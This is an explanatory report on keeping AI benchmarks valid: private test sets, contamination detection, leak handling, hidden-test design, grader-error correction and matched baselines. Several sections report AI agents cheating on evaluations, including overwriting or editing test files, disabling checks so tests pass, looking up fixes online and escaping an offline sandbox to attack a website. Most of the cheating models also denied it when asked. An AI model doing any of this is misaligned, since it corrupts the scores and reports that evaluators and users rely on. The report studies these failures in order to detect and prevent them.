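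7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the evaluation and releases the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, went first, using AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. It decrypted and graded the answers itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own private prompts about harmful content. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

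Outsiders therefore learn nothing from the pilot about how safe Gemini is, but it shows that two organisations can run such a test with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a public dataset). OpenMined is the nonprofit behind the software used in both trials. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The largest models would also need many linked processors, which the partners have yet to try.

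The pilot fell short of the design at step 6. Gemini uses Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against an approved list, but agreed to go ahead knowing this. Step 3 had weaknesses too. Outsiders can't rebuild Google's enclave operating system from its source code and get the same hash, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

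Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the software. The technical details support the claim that Google couldn't see the test prompts if the uninspected code didn't send them out and the attestation services gave accurate reports. In their announcement, Isaac and colleagues leave out these conditions and write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The pilot was still an improvement on a no-logging contract. With an ordinary hosted model, a careless employee could add stored prompts to a training set, but in the pilot somebody would probably have had to build a way to extract them first.

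An evaluator would also need a separate way to check that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, because the signed hash covers the software but not the weights, which arrive separately and stay hidden. The evaluator could, for example, send the same non-secret prompts to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. An enclave also can't help with items that have already leaked through a contractor or a website.

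### Twins, cutoff dates and recall probes

No protection is complete, so evaluators also need ways to detect a leak. The most direct is to write a new test set that closely matches the public one and see whether a system does worse on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

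The researchers hired people to write GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k, because language models were less accurate with large numbers.

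Three checks suggested that GSM8k and GSM1k were equally difficult. Crowd workers shown five problems picked out the one from GSM1k 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other workers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two older models, whose training data came from before GSM8k's publication, each did about equally well on both sets.

The first version of the study, from May 2024, reported that accuracy fell by up to 13 percentage points on 1,250 new problems. In the final version, posted that November, the set had 1,205 problems and the largest drop was 8 points. Even that figure is probably somewhat too high because of selection bias, since it is the largest of many drops. Several families of models did consistently worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought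 it likely that these models had learned arithmetic well enough to solve the problems without remembered answers.

GSM1k could also have leaked, because testing closed models meant sending the problems to the models' owners. The researchers believed the owners wouldn't train on them, but held back a few finished problems as a precaution. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard for GSM1k has been marked as deprecated since January 2025.

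Evaluators can also detect leaks without new items by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. Suppose one model's data ends in March 2025 and another's in September 2025, and both attempt the invented benchmark's bugs from that year. If both do worse on later bugs, those bugs may be harder. But if each model's pass rate falls after its own cutoff, the models have probably learned from the published fixes.

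This method has two practical weaknesses. A stated cutoff may cover only the main training run and omit later fine-tuning on newer material. The benchmark also has only about 100 bugs for each month of 2025. Even if the bugs are independent, a monthly pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so an evaluator would have to compare longer periods.

*Recall probes* test a model's memory directly. The evaluator might give the model the first half of an item to see whether it reproduces the rest, or give it only the number of a bug report and ask for the fix. OpenAI used such probes on SWE-bench Verified. If the model's word probabilities are available, the evaluator can also measure how likely it is to generate the item's exact text. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to generate GSM8k problems tended to do worse on the new set, though there were many exceptions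 (the squared rank correlation was 0.36 in the paper's final version). They concluded that memorised test items were probably only part of the explanation.

If a model reproduces the distinctive wording of an item, it was almost certainly trained on that item. Failure to reproduce the wording is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, because it may have learned from a paraphrase, or learned the solution without being able to quote it. Evaluators should run this test with canary strings or items that are already public, since sending private items to a hosted model would reveal them to its owner.

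### When a public-private gap is only noise

A benchmark with both public and private items allows a similar test without a specially written twin. Suppose it has 500 of each. A suspect model scores 78% on the public items and 66% on the private ones. The 12-point drop looks bad, but the private items may simply be harder. To find out, the evaluator runs some clean reference models, whose training data ended before the public items appeared. They average 70% and 64%, a drop of 6 points. The suspect's excess gap is therefore

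$$(78 - 66) - (70 - 64) = 6 \text{ points}$$

All four scores contain chance error. For a rough estimate, the evaluator can treat the references as one model and the four errors as independent. The standard error of the excess gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22 + 0.66 \times 0.34 + 0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.64 \times 0.36}{500}} = 0.041$$

or 4.1 points. The 95% range runs from about −2 to 14 points. If there were no real excess gap, chance alone would produce one of 6 points or more, in either direction, about one time in seven.

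Comparing the models item by item is more precise, because they were all tested on the same items. The suspect model leads by 8 points on the public set and by 2 on the private set, which again gives an excess of 6. If it disagrees with a reference model on 20% of the items in each set, the standard error falls to 2.8 points. The range is then about 0.5 to 11.5 points, which just excludes zero.

But that calculation assumes independent items. Suppose each set consists of 20 bugs from each of 25 repositories, and the item-by-item differences have a correlation of 0.05 within repositories, as in the earlier examples. The standard error then rises to 3.9 points, and the range widens to about −1.7 to 13.7, which includes zero again. To detect a 6-point excess reliably, the evaluator would need about 1,700 items in each set. An evaluator who tests many models should also expect false alarms, because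 at the usual 5% threshold about one clean model in 20 will show a significant excess gap in one direction or the other.

Even a real excess gap doesn't prove that the model trained on the items, because repeated tuning on the public set can produce the same pattern. Either way, the evaluator can report that the public score is inflated.

The Power Systems Agent Benchmark is a 2026 case with no sign of inflation. In June, Trashchenkov gave three AI agents 41 public tasks and 41 newly generated hidden ones. All three had higher average scores on the hidden tasks:

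| Agent | Public average | Hidden average |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode | 0.951 | 0.973 |

This is reassuring but weak evidence. Each agent attempted each task once, and one failed task changes the average by 2.4 points. The scores are also so close to the maximum that memorisation could hardly have raised them. And because the hidden tasks are public tasks with new numbers, an agent that had memorised the method for a public task would do well on both versions.

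Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so a gap test would have missed the leak. In a more realistic experiment, only 4 in 10,000 training examples were paraphrases of test items, and scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points.

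These gains mostly didn't carry over to other tests of similar abilities, so the models had probably learned to handle that kind of test item rather than to reason better in general. The evidence for this is thinner for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the comparison test. On other benchmarks, scores did rise more on the items used in training than on the rest. For example, training on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic raised scores by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the other.

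A gap test can catch a system that has memorised particular public items, but a small gap doesn't rule out contamination. An evaluator who finds no gap should still compare the system with clean reference models on a differently built test of the same ability. For software repair, that test could use bugs from private company code.

### After a leak

Suppose a contractor accidentally uploads the instructions and tests for 60 holdout bugs, 20 from each of three repositories. The maker stops using those items for new scores and tries to find out when the upload happened and who could have copied the files.

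Next, the maker marks the affected scores. If the upload happened in June and nobody noticed until October, scores from before June can stay as they are. Any system trained or tuned after the upload needs a warning next to its score. The maker can also recompute every system's score on the 440 remaining items, though the MuSR result suggests that training on the leaked items could have raised those scores too.

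If the leak happened through web access during the test, the evaluator can block the page and run the item again. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, after a better detection program found answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, it blocked the leaks and reran 11 flagged questions. The model still got eight of them right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. Rerunning is fairer, but it can't help when the answers are in the model's training data.

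The maker then replaces all three repositories with three of similar difficulty from the reserve. Even if only a few bugs from a repository had leaked, the maker would have to replace the others too, because developers would know which code to practise on. The changed set needs a new version number.

Finally, the maker and the developers have to trace whatever they derived from the leaked items. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes a project to recognise songs in concert recordings, in which some performances were in both the training and the test data. Values calculated from the mixed data were also contaminated, even in files that contained no audio. The project removed 1,120 derived files, some because of a separate measurement error. An earlier integrity check had passed only because both numbers it compared came from the same contaminated calculation.

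In the invented benchmark, the maker should discard any reworded versions of the leaked bugs and recalculate any difficulty ratings based on results from systems that may have seen those bugs. The maker can add the 60 leaked bugs to the development set. A developer who used them to choose a prompt or a model version can keep that choice, but needs a score on unleaked items to show how good it is.

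## Writing, running and auditing the hidden tests

Keeping items secret does little good if the tests that grade them are faulty or exposed.

### Why the evaluator has to own the tests

The evaluator should write or commission the hidden tests, store them, run them and decide when to change them. A developer who can see the tests can fit a system to them, even without meaning to. Suppose the only test for the calendar bug checks that a weekly 9:00 meeting still appears at 9:00 on Monday 31 March 2025, the day after European clocks went forward. A developer who knows this might adjust the prompt until the agent's repair passes, but the repair could still give the wrong time in October, when the clocks go back.

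An agent that can reach the tests while it works can copy the expected answers or change the tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests where an agent could overwrite them and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the automatic grader.

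### Writing tests from the stated requirements

A software project's own tests can reject correct repairs when a benchmark reuses them, because maintainers write a test to check one particular fix, and a different fix may be just as good. OpenAI describes two ways this happens, with an example of each from SWE-bench Verified.

A *narrow* test requires a detail of the original fix that the instructions leave open. One item concerns a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure but ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The task is to make the tool read the hints. The maintainers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mention, and the tests import that function by name. A repair that does the same job with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check any diagram.

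A *wide* test checks behaviour that the instructions don't specify. Another item comes from a change to a mathematics library that fixed three reported bugs in one function. The instructions describe only the third bug, in which the function misses a root equal to zero. The tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the third still fails.

To avoid both faults, the test writer should work from the instructions and look at the original fix only afterwards. For the calendar bug, the requirements might be:

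- A weekly meeting keeps its local starting time when the clocks go forward and when they go back.
- The same holds in time zones that change their clocks on other dates or never.
- Meetings before the clock change stay where they were.
- Everything else in the library works as before.

The tests should use only functions that already exist or that the instructions name. If a test needs anything else, the evaluator either adds it to the instructions or drops the test. Tests that cover several dates and time zones also catch a repair that subtracts an hour on one particular day.

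Zhu and colleagues recommend having people check the tests and also measuring the tests' quality objectively, for example by *code coverage*, the share of the program that the tests run. High coverage doesn't guarantee good tests, because a test can run a line of code without checking its result. Running the tests on several correct repairs written in different ways, which should all pass, and on several plausible but wrong ones, which should all fail, is more informative.

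### Running the tests out of the agent's reach

A sound run of the calendar item has five steps:

1. The harness sets up an environment with the saved code and the project's public tests. It removes anything that reveals the answer, such as later entries in the project's history, and turns off internet access.
2. The agent works until it submits a repair or runs out of time. The harness then closes the environment and keeps only the agent's changes to the program's source files.
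3. On a separate machine, the harness opens a clean copy of the project, applies the changes, restores the original test files and settings, and adds the hidden tests.
4. It runs the tests without a network connection and records the result where the submitted code can't change it.
5. Reviewers check the *transcript*, the full record of what the agent wrote and did.

*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, recommends most of these measures. CAISI built a tool to search transcripts from its earlier evaluations and found that all five models it checked on SWE-bench Verified had edited test files on at least one item. The edits didn't help the models, because the harness restored the files before grading.

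CAISI had allowed agents internet access so that they could install software, but OpenAI's o3 twice used it to look up the answer in a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. CAISI now runs coding benchmarks offline. In another benchmark, agents found an answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

Isolation can't stop an agent from submitting a bad repair that passes the tests. One item required fixing a bug that made an internal check fail under certain conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check, and the tests passed. The tool found five items out of 498 that o4-mini had passed by removing checks or adding special logic for the tests. Extra hidden tests with different values catch some of these repairs, and reviewers have to find the rest by reading the transcripts.

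### How often agents cheat

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement less valid. An agent can therefore cheat without breaking a stated rule. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the grader without doing the task.

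Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs for SWE-bench Verified, 0.3% for Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and 4.8% for CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit known software vulnerabilities. These averages can hide large differences between models. All five test-fitting passes on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, one of five models, and raised its score by one percentage point.

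A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found far more cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, agents passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. CAISI may have found less because the models it tested were probably older and because it counted only cases that its tool flagged and a person confirmed.

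Kouremetis also tried telling the agents not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four cheat more in some cases. Clear rules therefore help, but the evaluator also has to enforce them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares cheating across 20 models. Each model attempts ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Some of the results are:

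| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The error ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the tracker can't rank the models near the top precisely, though it clearly separates them from the two at the bottom. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than CAISI does. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using, which is bad conduct but wouldn't necessarily make a benchmark score wrong.

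For these reasons, nobody should subtract a model's rate in the tracker from its score on a coding benchmark. But the rates do show that one loophole can benefit some systems much more than others. Suppose a harness has a loophole on 10% of its items, and two systems can each repair half of the bugs without using it. On the items with the loophole that they can't repair, one system uses it 1% of the time and the other 60%. The first gains 0.05 percentage points and the second gains 3, so the second scores higher although the two are equally able.

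### Reviewing the transcripts

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long when agents work for hours, and reading a few will miss rare cheating. CAISI therefore has several language models review each transcript. Each reviewer model receives the task's intended solution and the original grade. It returns a confidence from 1 to 10 for each type of cheating, with a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People confirmed every case of successful cheating in the figures above.

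CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that no reviewer flagged. Giving the reviewers examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating made them more accurate, as did giving them the intended solutions. Clearer task rules also helped. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench to use only the information provided, even though CAISI thought it was reasonable for them to download the target program's source code. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they mean to enforce, and no others.

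Asking the agent whether it cheated can't replace this review. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

The evaluator also has to decide how to score runs in which the system cheated. CAISI mentions two options, discarding such runs or marking them as failures, and the choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a system repairs 50 of 100 bugs honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its raw score is 70%. If the evaluator discards the 20, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, so the system still benefits from cheating on bugs it might not have been able to repair. Marking them as failures gives 50%, which may be slightly harsh because the system might have repaired some of the 20 honestly. Where possible,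 the evaluator should close the loophole and run those items again for every system.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Cheating inflates scores, while a faulty test can make them too high or too low. To make SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the items that still caused problems.

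OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out 138 items that the model didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items:

| Fault | Share of the 138 items | Items | Share of all 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
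| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified items it examined, or 59%. That rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose items that a good model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 82 items are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the true share of faulty items could be higher because nobody audited the other 362.

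o3 consistently passed those 362 items, so their tests are unlikely to reject every correct repair, but they could still accept wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found wrong repairs passing on 26 items (5.2%) in SWE-bench Verified, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are incorrect as a result.

In the second half of its audit, OpenAI ran recall probes, in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item. GPT-5 had the item's description, its tests and the original fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much the answers revealed about the item. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much.

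All three models had memorized at least some items. Given part of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by another fix and quoted a code comment verbatim. Given only an item's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of its description and fix. OpenAI didn't report how many items each model had memorized, so the probes show contamination but not how much it raised the scores.

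Contamination can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The 31 items are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, and a model that had never seen the original fixes could miss most of those points even if it were equally good at repairing bugs.

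OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The same probes had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public items, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter examined each item's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 items as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

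In the first review, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied why models had failed. Because the agents could see the surrounding code, they could distinguish requirements that a careful programmer would infer from ones that nobody could guess. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This process identified 200 of the 731 items (27.4%) as broken.

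In the second review, five engineers examined each item. They formed their own opinion from the instructions, the tests and the original fix before they saw the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken items, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

The audit sorted the faults into four groups. Overly strict tests and underspecified instructions are what OpenAI had previously called narrow and wide tests. Low-coverage tests let incomplete repairs pass. Misleading instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

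The reviews differed most on lenient tests. Engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of all items, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because a filter based on failed attempts will tend to miss items that everyone passes too easily.

The best models had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 items, which is more than the number of sound items. The agents' count of 200 broken items left 531 sound ones (72.6%), and the engineers' count left 482. At least 56 passes by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers', therefore came from broken items. Lenient tests can explain only some of these passes, since they were the main fault in about 30 items by the first count and 69 by the second. To pass the rest, models must have inferred the unstated requirement from the surrounding code, guessed it or remembered the original fix. The score therefore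 mixes repair skill with luck and memory, and removing the broken items could change the ranking as well as the percentages.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

If an evaluator knows how often the tests make each kind of mistake, it can estimate how often a system really succeeds. Let $p$ be the system's true success rate, $r$ the share of its correct answers that the tests reject, and $a$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The observed score $s$ consists of the correct answers that pass and the wrong answers that pass:

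$$s = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{s-a}{1-r-a}$$

Suppose the tests reject 16% of correct repairs and accept 4% of wrong ones, and a system scores 80%. Its true success rate is then (0.80 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.16 − 0.04) = 0.76 / 0.80, or 95%. Out of 100 bugs, the tests pass on average 79.8 of the 95 correct repairs and 0.2 of the five wrong ones, for a total of 80.

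These errors also shrink the differences between systems' scores. When two systems face the same error rates, the gap between their scores is $1-r-a$ times the true gap, so in this example a true difference of 10 points appears as 8. A perfect system would score 84%. Applying the correction restores the true difference but increases the standard error by the same factor, so a standard error of 3.8 points, as on the invented holdout set, becomes 4.75.

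The formula is always true if $r$ and $a$ are the actual error rates for that system on those items. It fails when the evaluator borrows the rates from somewhere else, which can happen in several ways:

- The share of faulty items isn't the same as $r$. A faulty test may reject some correct repairs and accept others, so the 16.4% of faulty items in SWE-bench Verified can't simply take the place of $r$.
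- Systems differ. One that remembers the original fixes will use the expected function names, so narrow tests will reject fewer of its repairs. One that games the grader will have a higher $a$.
- Items differ. If the narrow tests are mostly on hard bugs, a weak system will rarely produce a correct repair for them to reject, and its $r$ will be lower than a strong system's.
- People may disagree about which repairs are correct. In the METR study mentioned earlier, maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the repairs that passed the tests, so by their standard $a$ would be much higher than 4%.

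The result is also sensitive to $r$. With $r$ at 10% instead of 16%, the same 80% score implies a true rate of 88%. With $r$ at 22%, the formula gives 103%, which is impossible, so at least one of the rates must be wrong. An evaluator who publishes a corrected score should therefore also publish the raw score and the range of plausible error rates.

### Why checking only the failures inflates the score

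Developers have good reason to investigate their systems' failures but little reason to question the passes. An audit that checks only failures can find false rejections but will miss false acceptances, so every correction raises the score.

Suppose a system correctly repairs 300 of the 500 holdout bugs, a true rate of 60%. The tests reject 30 of those repairs and accept 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so the system scores 290 out of 500, or 58%. If the evaluator checks all the failures and restores the 30 rejected repairs, the score rises to 64%. The audit has moved the score from 2 points below the true rate to 4 points above it. Dropping those 30 items from the benchmark instead would give 290 out of 470, or 61.7%, which is still too high.

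Choosing which items to audit based on one system's failures also favours that system. If OpenAI had removed the 82 faulty items from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated everyone's scores, o3 would probably have gained more than a rival that had lost points to different faulty tests. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark instead, so the problem didn't arise.

The remedy is to sample passes and failures separately. Let $w$ be the share of sampled passes that turn out to be wrong and $c$ the share of sampled failures that turn out to be correct. The true success rate is then about

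$$p = s(1-w) + (1-s)c$$

In the example, 20 of the 290 passes are wrong (6.9%) and 30 of the 210 failures are correct (14.3%). The estimate is 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.143 = 0.60, which matches the true success rate. Because the sample comes from the system's own results, the evaluator doesn't need error rates measured on other systems or items. If reviewers check 100 passes and 100 failures, sampling adds a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

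### An audit procedure

Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience and earlier research to write the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. Its first part covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can do a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second covers *outcome validity*, which means that the grader's result shows whether the agent did the task. The third covers what a benchmark's maker should report. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

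The maker of the invented benchmark could base an audit on the checklist, adding the tests and samples described above. Before release, the steps would be:

1. Run the hidden tests on the unrepaired code, where each item should fail, and on the original fix, where each should pass. Repeat this ten times to find tests that give different results on the same code.
2. Run an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, because some requests were impossible and the grader checked only that nothing had changed.
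3. Have two engineers repair each bug from the instructions alone, without seeing the original fix. If the tests reject a repair that both consider correct, either the tests or the instructions need changing.
4. Try several plausible wrong repairs on each item. If one passes, add a test that catches it.
5. Have someone try to reach the tests and answers from inside the agent's environment. Check also that nothing remains there from one item to the next.
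6. Store copies of everything the environment needs. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, and the score of one leading agent on that section was 28 points too low.

The third step is the most expensive, since 1,200 bugs would require 2,400 repairs. A maker who can't afford it could start with a random sample from each repository. Reviewers who only read the items may miss many faults. Three engineers screened each item for SWE-bench Verified, in more than 5,000 reviews in total, and at least 82 faulty items still ended up in the final set. It's easier to notice that a test rejects a correct repair when someone submits one than to foresee every repair it might wrongly reject.

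Once systems have run on the benchmark, the audit continues:

1. Have reviewer models check every transcript. People then read all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how much the models miss.
2. Look for odd patterns, such as easy items that every system fails or hard ones that weak systems pass. While revising CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one kind of attack. They found a shortcut in the environment, and closing it lowered success rates by 10 points.
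3. Draw random samples of passes and failures from every system. Give them to engineers who don't know which system produced each repair or whether it passed.
4. Where the engineers find a fault, correct the item and regrade every system's stored repair, including those that nobody sampled. If the correction changes the instructions, all the systems have to attempt the item again.
5. Publish the number of faults of each type, how the auditors chose the items they examined, and scores with and without the faulty items.

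AI agents can do much of the searching for faults, as they did for SWE-Bench Pro, but people should also check a sample of the items the agents don't flag. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI's detailed reviews covered only the 286 items the filter had flagged, so they couldn't measure how many faults it had missed.

The auditor of a public benchmark should release the label for each item so that other people can use the results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without these labels. Nobody else can recalculate old scores on the sound items or check whether they agree with the engineers. For the invented holdout set, the labels would reveal something about the secret items, so the evaluator could publish the totals and let an outside auditor examine the labels under a confidentiality agreement.

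## Choosing matched baselines and counting total cost

Suppose a company reports that its new agent repairs 60% of the 500 holdout bugs, while last year's agent repaired 54%. Both numbers may be right if the bugs are secret and the tests are sound. But if the new agent had four attempts at each bug and the old one had one, the extra attempts could explain the whole gap. To credit a difference to the system itself, the evaluator needs a matched baseline and a full account of the resources used to produce each result.

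### What has to match

On the calendar bug, two systems could differ in any of these conditions:

- Items: both should attempt the same bugs, in the same version of the benchmark.
- Tools: an agent that can run the project's public tests will catch mistakes that an agent limited to reading files will miss.
- Information: one harness may leave the project's later history in place, including the fix.
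- Time and hardware: on a slow machine, an agent may use up its hour installing the library.
- Attempts: four tries beat one, especially if the agent can tell which try worked.
- Harness: the prompts, the memory and the way the software shortens a long conversation all affect the result.
- Tuning effort: the developer may have adjusted the new agent for months and run the baseline with its default settings.

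What to hold fixed depends on the claim. An evaluator runs two models in the same harness to compare the models, or runs the same model in two harnesses to compare the harnesses. A buyer choosing between finished products should let each use its own harness, since that is what the buyer would get, but test them on the same items with the same limits on time and money.

Tuning effort is the hardest condition to match because it happens before the test. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) controlled it in experiments where AI coding agents improved the harnesses of other agents. Each coding agent could request up to eight evaluations, and a program blocked any more. None could see the final test data or switch to a stronger model. The researchers ran every set-up three times on each of five tasks, because the same coding agent can find a good improvement on one run and a poor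 one on the next. A benchmark maker could apply a similar rule to human developers by allowing the same number of scored runs and engineering hours for the new agent as for the baseline.

### How far the harness moves a score

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tests models on the 731 public items of SWE-Bench Pro with one harness for all of them. This harness, Terminus-2, gives the model a command line and no other tools. Every task gets 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes. To check the set-up, CAIS also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives these results next to the developers' figures:

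| Model | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 points in the common harness. Switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowers the smaller OpenAI models' scores much more than GPT-5.4's, and it lowers the older GPT-5's score by 25 points.

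A common harness makes the conditions equal, but it may still suit one company's models better than another's. Terminus-2 scores measure how well each model works with a bare command line, but OpenAI's customers would mostly use Codex. It's best to publish scores from both harnesses, as CAIS did here for the OpenAI models.

Even with the same harness, CAIS's score for GPT-5.4 was 3 points below OpenAI's. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the items are independent, so the gap could be due to chance or to a difference in settings, such as how much of the answer agents can find in the environment. CAIS hid each project's history and blocked access to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, but warns that other copies of the benchmark may still let agents find the fixes in those places.

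### Simple baselines

A complicated agent should have to beat a plain model that simply tries again. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, showed why, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The problems come with example tests, so an agent can check its own answer before submitting it. Kapoor and colleagues reran three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, which debug their code, explore alternative solutions or reflect on their mistakes. They compared them with three baselines that take a few lines of code:

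- Retry: call the model up to five times, stopping when an answer passes the example tests.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the model's temperature (the setting for how random its output is) with each try.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one whenever the answer fails.

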